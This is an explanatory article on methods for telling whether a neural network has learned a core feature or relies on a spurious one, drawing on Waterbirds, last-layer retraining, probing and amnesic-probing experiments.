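# How to tell whether a neural network has learned a core feature

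## Core features, spurious features and what "learned" can mean

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of several classes. A neural network does this with many numerical weights, which training adjusts until the network's predictions match the labels on a set of training examples. Often more than one property of the input predicts the label in those examples. The core feature is the property that the task's designers want the prediction to depend on. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training examples but not in general.

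A classifier that relies on a spurious feature fails on inputs where that feature predicts the wrong label. This failure has at least two possible explanations. The network may represent the core feature but give it too little weight, or it may not represent the core feature at all. Researchers have several tests to distinguish these explanations, but the tests can disagree, partly because people mean different things by "learned".

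### The Waterbirds data set

Much of the research uses Waterbirds, a data set that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted each one onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The label is "waterbird" for seabirds and waterfowl and "landbird" for all other species. In the training set, about 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background, which makes the background a spurious feature.

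Two bird types and two backgrounds give four groups, where a group means all examples that share one combination of label and spurious feature. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, list their sizes:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,225 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,225 |
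| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

A rule that used only the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, or 95%, but would get every image in the two small groups wrong. Average accuracy is therefore weak evidence of whether a classifier recognises birds, and the usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues' network reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group of the test set. They weighted the average by each group's share of the training data, so waterbirds on land make up little more than 1% of it. The same network classified all its training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so the problem shows up only when the network is tested on new images.

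The validation and test sets split each bird type evenly between the two backgrounds. One can draw a balanced set from data like these, meaning a set of labelled examples with equal numbers from every group, so that the background no longer predicts the label. The smallest validation group has 133 images, so a balanced set drawn from the validation data can have at most 532. Hill and colleagues note that some Waterbirds images are mislabelled. Like most users of the data set, they left those labels uncorrected, so a classifier that recognised every bird would still score below 100%.

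Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) define these terms more formally in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. They split the input x into two parts, x_c and x_s. The part x_c is core if its distribution given the label, p(x_c | y), is the same in training and test data. The part x_s is spurious if p(x_s | y) changes between them. Under this definition, whether a feature is core depends on the task. If the task is to name the background instead of the bird, the bird becomes the spurious feature, and networks trained on that reversed task rely on the bird.

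### One failure, several internal states

To study what a network has learned, researchers usually divide it into a representation and a head. The representation is the vector of activations that the network computes from an input at a chosen layer, by default the second-to-last. The head is the final layer, usually linear, that turns this vector into a prediction. In ResNet-50, the 50-layer image network used in most Waterbirds experiments, the representation is a list of 2,048 numbers, and the head computes a weighted sum of them for each class. A probe is a separate predictor that researchers train to predict some property from the representation while keeping the network frozen.

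In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) state that worst-group performance depends on both how well the representation captures the core feature and how much weight the head gives it. Low worst-group accuracy can come from a weakness in either and is compatible with at least four internal states.

In the mildest case, a core feature is represented but unused, meaning that a probe can recover it from the representation although the predictions do not depend on it. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) measured 74.9% accuracy on the worst group for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training on Waterbirds. Replacing only the head with one trained on balanced images raised this to 92.9%, so the information about the bird must already have been in the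 representation. The original network did make some use of that information, since a classifier that ignored the bird entirely would score near zero on the worst group.

The same experimenters also tried eight training configurations. The original network's worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% across them, but with a new head it stayed between 88.0% and 93.1%. So networks with very different worst-group accuracy can have representations of similar quality, at least when measured with a linear head. In a related result, Barsbey and colleagues report that networks trained with a larger learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) rely more on the core feature.

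Other networks contain the core feature in degraded form. ColorMNIST is a set of handwritten digits in which each class has its own colour in most of the training images. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network with colour matching class in 99.5% of these images, and it scored 0% on the worst group. A new head raised this to 80.4%. A network trained without any link between colour and class reached 94.5%. With five classes, 80.4% is far above guessing, but it is still well below the score of the network that had no shortcut available.

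*Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) traces one form of degradation to a step in many convolutional networks that averages each grid of activations into a single number. Chew and Wang used pictures that join a handwritten digit (the spurious feature) to a photograph of an object (the core feature). They found that the digit and the object activated the same grids at different places, and that the averaging mixed them. To measure the effect, they swapped one half of the picture at a time and recorded how much the output changed. The object half accounted for 69.9% of the total change in the original network and 81.6% after they gave it a new head. When they replaced the averaging with a trainable weighting of locations, it accounted for 95.2%, about the same as in a network trained on pictures where the digit predicted nothing (95.6%). The object was therefore available just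 before the averaging and hard to separate from the digit afterwards. These pictures are a favourable case because the object and digit never overlap, whereas a bird in a forest is surrounded by forest.

A network may also represent the core feature at an earlier layer and lose some or all of it before the head. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, trained linear probes at every layer of frozen networks. The best earlier layer beat the last one by 16.8 percentage points on a coloured-digit task and by 6.3 points on a face data set with several spurious features. These results show that an earlier layer can be a better place to look for the core feature, but not that the feature is wholly absent from the last layer.

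Finally, the core feature may be missing, meaning that it is in the input but nobody can recover it from the representation. The closest example on Waterbirds comes from networks that Kirichenko and colleagues trained from random initial weights, without the usual pretraining on other photographs. Worst-group accuracy was 6.9%, so the networks relied almost entirely on the background. A new head raised worst-group accuracy only to 53.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. Their explanation is that 4,795 images are too few to learn useful image features from scratch. This result covers only linear heads on one layer, and a different probe might recover more of the core feature.

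*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) theoretically analyses a simplified network with one part for the core feature and one for the spurious feature. If the spurious feature is frequent and strong enough, the part that handles it learns faster, and the output follows the spurious feature at first. The other part can still catch up later, so whether the network has learned the core feature may depend on when in training one checks.

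How to repair a classifier depends on which of these states it is in. If the network represents the bird but doesn't use it, a new head may be enough, and it can be fitted by logistic regression on a few hundred images. If the bird is clearest at an earlier layer, the new head can be attached there instead. If the bird is missing, no head will help, and the network needs a new representation, from more data or from better pretraining (earlier training on another, larger data set). Retraining the whole network on the small balanced set doesn't remove that need. When Kirichenko and colleagues tried this on Waterbirds, training all layers from scratch, worst-group accuracy was 35.6%.

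A wrong diagnosis can waste effort in the other direction too. Group DRO is a training method that minimises the loss on the worst group, and it needs a group label for every training image. Izmailov and colleagues found that it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 68.8% to 90.6%, but that nearly all of the gain came from the head rather than from better features of the birds. When they fitted new heads to both networks, the ordinarily trained network scored 91.1% and the Group DRO network scored 90%.

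### Five choices behind every criterion

Anyone who tests whether a network has learned the core feature chooses a layer, a family of probes, the probing data, a threshold for success and a baseline, even if they don't mention these choices.

The effect of the choice of layer depends on the data used to train the probe, as Uselis and Oh's results on Waterbirds show. They compared the representation just before the head with the one a layer earlier in the same network. With probes trained on images where the background did not predict the label, worst-group accuracy was about the same at the later layer (93.9%) and the earlier one (94.0%). With probes trained on the original, skewed training images, it was 79.4% at the later layer and 86.7% at the earlier one. Someone with only the skewed images would conclude that the last stage of the network damages the core feature, which the results from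 balanced images would not support.

A probe trained on skewed data can rely on the background, just as the original head did. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of small to large groups in the new head's training data. The new head outperformed ordinary training only when its data were better balanced than the original training set. A poor score from a probe trained on skewed data is therefore weak evidence that the representation lacks information about the bird.

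Whether a feature counts as "recoverable" depends on which family of probes is used. A linear probe computes only weighted sums of the activations. A nonlinear probe can combine activations in more complicated ways and may find a feature that a linear one cannot. But a sufficiently powerful probe with enough examples could learn to recognise birds from the raw pixels, so we could not infer anything about the network from its success. The probe therefore has to be limited in some way, though no limit is obviously the correct one.

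The accuracy threshold for saying that a network has learned a core feature is mostly a matter of convention. Most people would call 92.9% on a two-class task a success, but not 53.9%. The 80.4% on ColorMNIST is harder to classify because it is four times the rate of guessing but 14 points below the accuracy of a network trained without the shortcut. Comparing against such a network seems more informative than using a fixed threshold, because it accounts for wrong labels and the difficulty of the task. However, it requires training a second network.

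### Decodable now, or learned in this run

The baseline is the choice most likely to change what a result means. Most Waterbirds experiments start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes many birds. Izmailov and colleagues took such a ResNet-50 and fitted a new head on balanced images, without training the rest of the network on Waterbirds. Its accuracy on the worst group was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% after ordinary training on Waterbirds. For ConvNext Large, a bigger network pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet, the accuracy was 94% before that training and 94.3% after.

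Saying that a network has "learned" a core feature can mean that the feature is decodable from the network as it stands, or that the network learned it in this training run. In the pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, the core feature is decodable, but only the last few percentage points of the probe's score came from this training run. Training contributed more on CelebA, a data set of celebrity faces where hair colour is the core feature and gender is the spurious one. Kirichenko and colleagues measured 73.1% with ImageNet features alone and 88.3% after training on the faces. A network that started from random weights reached 85.0%, so on this task most of what the probe finds can come from the training run.

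Training can also suppress a feature, meaning that the feature becomes harder to decode than it was from the same network before training. Izmailov and colleagues saw this happen to gender in many of their CelebA networks, where it is harmless because gender is the spurious feature. Training could also suppress a core feature, and testing only the trained network would not reveal this. For example, if a probe recovers the bird from the trained network's representation 85% of the time, its accuracy may have been lower or higher before training.

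Which claim matters depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants a working bird classifier needs to know what is decodable now, but not where it came from. For a researcher asking whether ordinary training picks up core features despite a shortcut, the 92.9% on Waterbirds is poor evidence unless it is compared with the 88.2%.

A test can wrongly indicate that the network learned a feature when pretraining had supplied it or the probe learned it from the probing data. It can also miss a feature the network has if the experimenter looked at the wrong layer, allowed only linear probes, or had too few balanced examples. Precautions against one error tend to make the other more likely. For example, a more powerful probe with more data is less likely to miss the feature, but more likely to learn it from the probing data.

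## Testing whether the network uses the core feature

A probe can show that the core feature is recoverable from a representation, but not whether the network uses it to make predictions. To test that, an experimenter has to change the input or the representation and see whether the predictions change. Either kind of edit can alter more than the intended property, so the conclusion depends heavily on the controls.

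### Editing the input

Waterbirds suits input edits because each image is a bird pasted onto a background. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, which keeps the bird and removes the spurious feature. They trained pretrained ResNet-50 networks on several versions of the data and measured worst-group accuracy on ordinary and grey-background test images:

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Grey-background test images |
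|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

With a 100% match, every bird in the training set appeared on its matching background, so the background alone was enough to get every label right. The network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary images but 94% on grey images, less than two points below that of the network trained on grey images. So its predictions depend on the bird, at least when there is no background to use instead. The reversed task gave a similar result. When the label was the background and the bird type matched it perfectly in training, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds.

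The network in the last row of the table was trained on grey images, which gave it no chance to associate water with waterbirds. It still scored only 75.2% on ordinary images, about the same as the network trained with a 95% match. Some of the loss on ordinary images may therefore come from unfamiliar scenery or associations from pretraining, rather than from a shortcut learned from the Waterbirds labels.

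To find out why removing the background helped so much, Kirichenko and colleagues looked at the logits, which are the scores the head gives each class before the network picks the highest. They compared the logit for a full image with the logits for the same bird on grey and for the same background without a bird. The first was close to the sum of the other two:

logit(bird and background) ≈ logit(bird alone) + logit

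They call this logit additivity. A linear head doesn't guarantee it, because the earlier layers could have mixed the bird and the background in a way that made their contributions non-additive. The result suggests that the network processes the two almost independently and adds their contributions at the end.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a particular waterbird adds 2 to the margin of "waterbird" over "landbird", and that a forest background subtracts 3. The margin is then −1, so the network classifies the image as a landbird. On a grey background the margin is +2 and the classification is correct. The network used the bird in both images, but the forest outweighed it in the first. The core feature in an ordinary Waterbirds network is therefore more accurately described as underweighted than as unused.

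For the same reason, even a worst-group accuracy of zero doesn't prove that the core feature has no influence. The feature could shift every logit slightly without changing any answer. One would have to compare the logits to find out.

Kirichenko and colleagues pointed out a problem with this kind of edit when using their Dominoes images. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half (the spurious feature) and a harder picture, such as a coat or a dress, in the bottom half (the core feature). They blacked out the digit to test whether the network could classify the bottom half. But a 1 usually has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a network that relies on the top half may treat a blank one as evidence for a 1. The network may then fail the test even though its representation contains the core feature. For this reason, they also trained a new head on balanced images, though that test has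 problems too.

This objection casts more doubt on low scores than on high ones. A blank region that resembles one class pushes the network's predictions for every image towards that class. This lowers accuracy on the other class, and worst-group accuracy is the score of whichever class does worse. If grey had strongly pushed predictions towards water or land, the worst group could hardly have reached 94%. Researchers can also swap regions between images instead of blanking them, as Chew and Wang did with their pictures of digits and objects.

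Rewording can remove a spurious feature from text. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A typical spurious feature here is a negation word, which is more common in contradictory pairs. They first look at counter-evidence groups, which are examples that contain the feature but whose correct label is not the one it suggests. If the classifier predicts the suggested label more often there than on examples without the feature, a language model rewrites examples to remove the feature while preserving the relation between the sentences. They then measure how far the probability of the suggested label falls.

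They applied this to ten cues that correlated with a label in the training data. BERT, a language model from 2018, relied on nine of them, and its successor RoBERTa relied on six. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though the odds of the associated label were ten times higher when it was present. A strong correlation between a cue and a label therefore doesn't prove that a classifier uses the cue.

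In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 6 did not preserve the correct label. The rewrites also often removed several cues together, so the measured effect is an upper bound on the effect of each single cue.

A larger limitation is that this test only measures reliance on the spurious feature. A classifier that relies on "never" may also rely on the meaning of the sentences, just as the Waterbirds network relied on both bird and background. Ravuru and Srivastava's results on sentiment show how little the test reveals about core features. They tested sentiment words as cues and found that BERT relied on none of the five they could check in one data set and none of the eight in another. They expected this, because such words express what the task measures. But the rewrites had to preserve the sentiment, so they could only replace one negative expression with another. An unchanged prediction shows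 that BERT did not need that particular word, but not whether it used the sentiment. A test of the core feature has to change the correct answer, for example by replacing the waterbird with a landbird and keeping the forest.

### Editing the representation

Input edits require pairs of inputs that differ in only one property. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that such pairs are readily available only in toy settings. The alternative is to delete the property from the representation and let the rest of the network run as usual.

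Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used this approach to ask which grammatical properties BERT uses when it predicts words. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property, such as part of speech, from the representation. The probe's weights pick out directions in the space of activations that carry the property.
2. Remove those directions from every representation. For a single direction w, this means replacing the vector h with h − (w·h / w·w) w, which makes the probe's weighted sum zero for every input.
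3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does appreciably better than always guessing the most common value.
4. Pass the edited vectors to the rest of the network and measure its accuracy on the original task.

Any deletion might do harm, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions. As a second control, they gave the network the deleted property back as an explicit label and fine-tuned the later layers. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage. These are their results for the final layer, in percent:

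| Property | Guessing | Probe | Word prediction before | After deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 13.2 | 89.5 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity type | 86.1 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
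| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that a probe can decode but the network doesn't use. A probe found the start of a phrase 85% of the time, yet deleting this information made word prediction very slightly better. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with the effect of deletion, although six is a small sample.

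"Unused" here means unused in the last layer, on inputs where BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, deleting phrase-start information from the last layer lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and deletions in the middle layers had a larger effect. A property can be unused in the last layer because earlier layers have already used it.

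*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts that later researchers have required such deletions to be both complete, so that none of the property remains, and selective, so that other information survives. The 2020 method was not very selective; for grammatical relations, it removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties in the table. With the original method, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion for two of the three.

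They then tried two methods that remove only one direction per class. Mean projection finds the directions from the differences between class averages, and LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. For coarse part of speech, word prediction fell from 94.1% to 86.9% with mean projection and to 90.2% with LEACE, while random deletions of the same size left it at about 94%. BERT seems to use part of speech, but most of the 32-point drop reported in 2020 probably came from deleting other information. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues lacked the data to repeat the phrase-boundary experiments, but excessive deletion is unlikely to explain those results, since accuracy did not fall.

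Incomplete deletion is a more serious worry when a test suggests that the network doesn't use a property. All these methods remove only linear information, and later nonlinear layers might use what remains. Later layers can also compensate for a deletion. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that when experimenters disable some of a language model's components, others partly take over. A small effect may then understate how much the intact network uses the property.

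Both problems are smaller if the experimenter deletes the directions just before a linear head, as would be possible on Waterbirds. No later layer could then compensate, and after LEACE the head would give waterbirds and landbirds the same average score. The experimenter would need balanced images to find the directions, as with any probe.

Decodable properties that have little effect also occur in newer kinds of network. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) covers networks that solve Sudoku, mazes and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Linear probes could decode many task variables from the networks' activations, but deleting the directions the probes found had effects that were weak or comparable to those of random deletion.

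Instead of deleting a property, an experimenter can set it to a different value. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies networks that control robots, defines a signal as steerable if changing it changes the network's behaviour to match. For example, if an experimenter edits the activations so that a probe reads a mug's position as higher, the robot should reach higher. On Waterbirds, an experimenter could move a landbird's representation towards "waterbird" and check whether the prediction changes to match. A match is more convincing than a loss of accuracy, because almost any damage can lower accuracy but is unlikely to produce the specific change the experimenter predicted.

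### Properties that the task does not need

The experiments so far test what a trained network uses. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, instead trained networks on data in which a chosen property could not help predict the label. The task was again to judge the relation between two sentences. They trained one network only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not distinguish the labels. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equally large sample without this restriction. They then froze both networks and trained probes to tell past from present tense in other sentences.

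In one of the architectures, the probe for tense scored 82.8% when tense had been useless in training and 82.9% when it had been free to vary, against 50% for guessing. The probe for whether the subject was singular or plural scored 78.8% and 79.5%. Probe accuracy was almost the same whether or not the property could help with the task.

Much of the information came from pretrained word embeddings, the word vectors the networks started with. In a further comparison on the full training data, replacing these with random vectors cut the probe's accuracy on tense from 82.5% to 61.4%. This was still above chance, and accuracy still depended little on whether tense had varied in training.

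Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b". They inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" didn't affect the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. The probe did worse on networks with smaller representations, so networks may keep irrelevant information partly because they have spare capacity.

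A probe's success therefore cannot show that a network relies on the bird or the background. Replacing the head of a Waterbirds classifier can make it rely less on the background, but the frozen representation still contains exactly as much information about the background as before.

### Does representing a feature require using it?

Some philosophers would object to the phrase "represented but unused". Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a network's activations represent a property: the activations carry information about the property, the network uses that information to perform its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. If the second criterion is strictly required, a network cannot represent a property without using the information about it.

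The case for requiring use is that representations are supposed to explain behaviour. If BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, one explanation is that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. That explains the error only if part-of-speech information affects BERT's answer. Harding describes the criteria as building blocks for a theory but doesn't call them necessary and sufficient. She also acknowledges a weaker sense of "representation", common in machine learning, in which any internal activation counts.

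One reply is that "represented" can mean "available to a new head". On ColorMNIST, for example, the information about digit shapes in the activations explains why a new head worked so much better, even if it explains little about the original predictions. Ravichander and colleagues have doubts about probes, but they accept using them to find out what information in a representation is available for a later task, however that information got there.

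Harding's account allows this reply because it makes representation relative to a task and to the part of the system that reads the activations. The same activations might represent the digit for the new head but not for the old one. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that making representation relative to a task makes claims about what a network represents much less general. It also seems odd that frozen activations would start to represent a digit because someone attached a different head, though less so if representation is a property of the whole system.

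Hu and colleagues instead call information "represented" if it is decodable, and "computationally implicated" if later computation uses it. Under these definitions, it is ordinary to find information that is represented but unused. They give the example of human vision, where experimenters can decode an object's category from large parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.

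The dispute is mostly about words, since both sides agree that decoding a feature from a network does not by itself show that the network uses it. But it affects how to read a claim that a network "represents" the core feature when the only evidence is a probe. The probe may be enough to support the claim in Hu and colleagues' sense, but Harding's sense also requires an experiment showing that the network's output depends on the feature.

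## Linear decodability: retraining the last layer on balanced data

A feature is linearly decodable from a representation if a weighted sum of the activations recovers it on new inputs. The usual test for core features is last-layer retraining, also known as deep feature reweighting (DFR). Kirichenko and colleagues developed it in 2022 to repair classifiers. But the retrained layer is also a linear probe for the core feature, so its accuracy can be used to measure how well that feature can be linearly decoded from the frozen representation.

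### The procedure

On Waterbirds, the test has seven steps:

1. Train the whole network as usual on the skewed training set, then freeze it and discard its head.
2. Run the validation images, which the network has not trained on, through the frozen network and record the 2,048 activations for each one.
3. Build a balanced set by keeping every image from the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each other group.
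4. Standardise each activation, so that it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the images used to fit the new head.
5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the bird type, with an L1 penalty (a cost proportional to the absolute size of each weight).
6. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the ten sets of weights.
7. Apply the averaged head to the test images and report worst-group accuracy.

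For labels y = ±1, the fit in step 5 chooses weights w and an offset b that minimise

|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d| + C · Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·zᵢ + b)))

Here zᵢ is the list of standardised activations for image i, and a smaller C means a stronger penalty. Kirichenko and colleagues tried seven values of C between 0.01 and 1. They fitted heads on half of the validation data, kept the value of C that gave the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, then refitted on all the validation data.

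The penalty matters because a balanced Waterbirds set has at most 532 images, far fewer than the 2,048 activations, so a linear rule can usually fit any labels. An L1 penalty sets many weights to zero, which stops the head from using activations that are irrelevant to the bird. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7% on Waterbirds instead of 92.9%, and 86.0% on CelebA instead of 88.3%.

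Averaging several heads uses more of the data, because every subset contains the same images from the smallest group but different ones from the larger groups. On CelebA, a single head scored 85% and the average of three scored 88.6%, with little gain from adding more. The probe remains linear because an average of linear heads is also linear.

### Why the images must be new and balanced

An ordinarily trained network can classify all its rare training images correctly and still fail on new images of the same kind. When this happens, its activations for the training images are a poor guide to those for new images. When Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the new head to a balanced subset of the training images, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 80.7%, compared with 88.3% for a head fitted to validation images.

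To check this explanation, they removed the smallest CelebA group, blond men, from the network's training data and used those images only to fit the head. The original network scored 21.7% on its worst group, and the new head scored 89.0%. So training images worked for fitting the head as long as the network had not already fitted the ones from the rare group.

The Waterbirds results are less clear. The new head scored 90.2% with reused training images and 89.9% when the network had never seen the two small groups. The smallest training group has 56 images, so a balanced set drawn from the training data has at most 224. That small size may explain some of the gap to 92.9%.

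Balance matters because a head fitted to skewed data can gain accuracy by using the background. Hill and colleagues suspected that new heads might succeed for another reason, that training pulls each class's activations towards a class average dominated by the large groups and fresh images escape this effect. They found little sign of the effect, even after more than three times the usual amount of training.

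Their experiments varied the ratio of small to large groups from 5% to 100%. The new head's worst-group accuracy was close to that of an entire network trained on data with the same ratio. Across ratios, the two accuracies had a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and on CivilComments, a set of online comments. Scores from two experiments are therefore hard to compare unless the probing data were balanced to the same degree.

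Training on groups of equal size doesn't always give the best linear head, though. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues explain this by citing earlier evidence that the best mixture for that task contains more examples from the large groups. On such a task, the standard procedure can slightly underestimate what a linear head could achieve.

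The balancing method also matters. Instead of discarding images from the large groups, one can keep them all and sample images from the small groups more often during training. On CelebA, a head trained this way on validation images scored 67.7%, compared with 88.3% for the standard method. Kirichenko and colleagues also fitted the two heads with different procedures, so the balancing method may not explain the whole gap.

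A balanced set only breaks correlations that someone has labelled. For example, if the waterbirds in the photographs also tended to be larger and nobody had recorded size, the new head could score well by using size, without recognising the birds.

### Results from 2022

Kirichenko and colleagues applied the test to two image tasks with ResNet-50 and two text tasks with BERT. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge how two sentences are related, and negation words are the spurious feature. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the spurious feature is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims. Accuracies are in percent:

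| Data set | Worst group, original head | Worst group, new head | Average, original head | Average, new head | Worst group, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 | 69.9 |

Average accuracy fell because most examples belong to the large groups, where the spurious feature usually gives the right answer. On the text tasks, the retrained last layer still misclassified at least a quarter of the worst group. Group DRO, which trains the whole network, did only 3 points better on MultiNLI and no better on CivilComments, so the remaining errors may be due more to hard or mislabelled examples than to BERT's representation lacking part of the core feature.

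On ColorMNIST, Kirichenko and colleagues could set the strength of the correlation. They trained a small convolutional network to sort the coloured digits into five classes (0 or 1, 2 or 3, and so on). Worst-group accuracies are again in percent:

| Training images where colour matches class | Original head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1 | 93.8 |
| 90% | 66.0 | 92.6 |
| 95% | 40.8 | 91.6 |
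| 99.5% | 0.0 | 80.4 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 77.3 |

When colour matched class in up to 95% of cases, the new head's accuracy was within 3 points of the 94.5% reached by a network trained with no link between colour and class. The original head's accuracy had fallen by more than half. Above 95%, the digit became harder to decode. With a perfect match, digit shape could not improve the training predictions at all, but the new head still scored 77.3%, compared with 20% for guessing. Some of that accuracy may come from activations that reveal shapes without any training on the digits' classes.

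The core feature is harder to learn in the Dominoes images, which show a handwritten 0 or 1 above a more complex picture. In the three versions of the dataset, the lower picture is a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from random initial weights on sets in which the top half matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the images. They compared the new head's accuracy with the accuracy of a network trained and tested on images with the top half blacked out.

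At 95% and 99%, the new head almost matched this comparison network for all three kinds of picture. At 100%, the original networks scored 0% on the worst group. The new head scored 99% for the 7s and 9s. For clothing and vehicles, it did about as well as a new head on a network trained only on the 0s and 1s, which scored 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles. With two classes, 61.4% is not far above guessing, so when the shortcut is perfect and the core feature is much harder to learn, the network can end up with little information about the core feature that a linear head can use.

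With natural photographs, fitting a new head also fell far short of training the whole network. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture. On images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, a ResNet-50 followed the shape 21.4% of the time. Fitting a new head to ImageNet pictures without their usual textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%. Shape information was available to a linear head, but much less so than in a network that had relied on shape throughout training.

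### From repair to measurement

Izmailov and colleagues, also in 2022, used last-layer retraining as a general measure of representations. They trained networks in different ways, retrained each one's last layer by the same procedure, and compared the resulting worst-group accuracies. They used six data sets, including satellite photographs and chest X-rays, and trained 78 networks on Waterbirds alone.

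They also ran the procedure with the spurious feature as the label. On Waterbirds, they fit a linear head to predict the background and reported its accuracy on the group where it did worst. For a ResNet-50 trained without data augmentation (random changes to the training images), this accuracy was 91.4%, similar to the scores for predicting the bird. Both features were therefore easy to decode linearly, and a head could rely on either one.

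The measure separated changes to the representation from changes to the head. On CelebA, networks trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had the lowest worst-group accuracy by about 5 points with their original heads, but the highest with new ones. Weight decay had reduced reliance on gender without making hair colour easier to decode. Across all six data sets, methods designed to protect the worst group improved on ordinary training by at most 1 to 2 points once both had new heads.

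Architecture and pretraining had larger effects. The best network, a ConvNext Large, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA with ordinary training and a new head. On every image data set except the chest X-rays, networks with higher average accuracy on data like the training set also tended to score higher with new heads.

Some of the comparisons are weaker. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that erasing random blocks of the training images encourages networks to learn the background, because a block is more likely to cover the whole bird than the whole background. Their evidence includes a background score of 91.8% with this augmentation and 91.4% without it. But the score without augmentation varied by about 0.5 points between runs, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

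A new head can also improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to the spurious feature. The satellite training photographs were taken before 2016, while the validation and test photographs are from 2016 and 2017, so a head fitted to validation photographs can adapt to the later images as well as to the core feature. Izmailov and colleagues use this to explain why a new head improved the best Group DRO networks only on the satellite data.

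*The Rich and the Simple* (2025) applies a version of the measure to two common training algorithms, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam. The inputs are strings of +1s and −1s, and the core feature is a more complex function of them than the spurious one. After training, the experimenters fit a new last layer to the core function f_c and compute the *decoded core correlation*:

E[f_c(x) · sign(f(x))]

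Here f is the network with its new layer, and E is the average over all possible strings, each equally likely. If f_c takes only the values +1 and −1, the score equals twice the accuracy minus one, so guessing gives 0 and perfect decoding gives 1.

Compared with SGD, Adam gave a higher decoded core correlation, a lower decoded spurious correlation and higher test accuracy. The paper's explanation is that Adam encourages networks to use the core feature. The test accuracy is better evidence for this than the decoding scores are.

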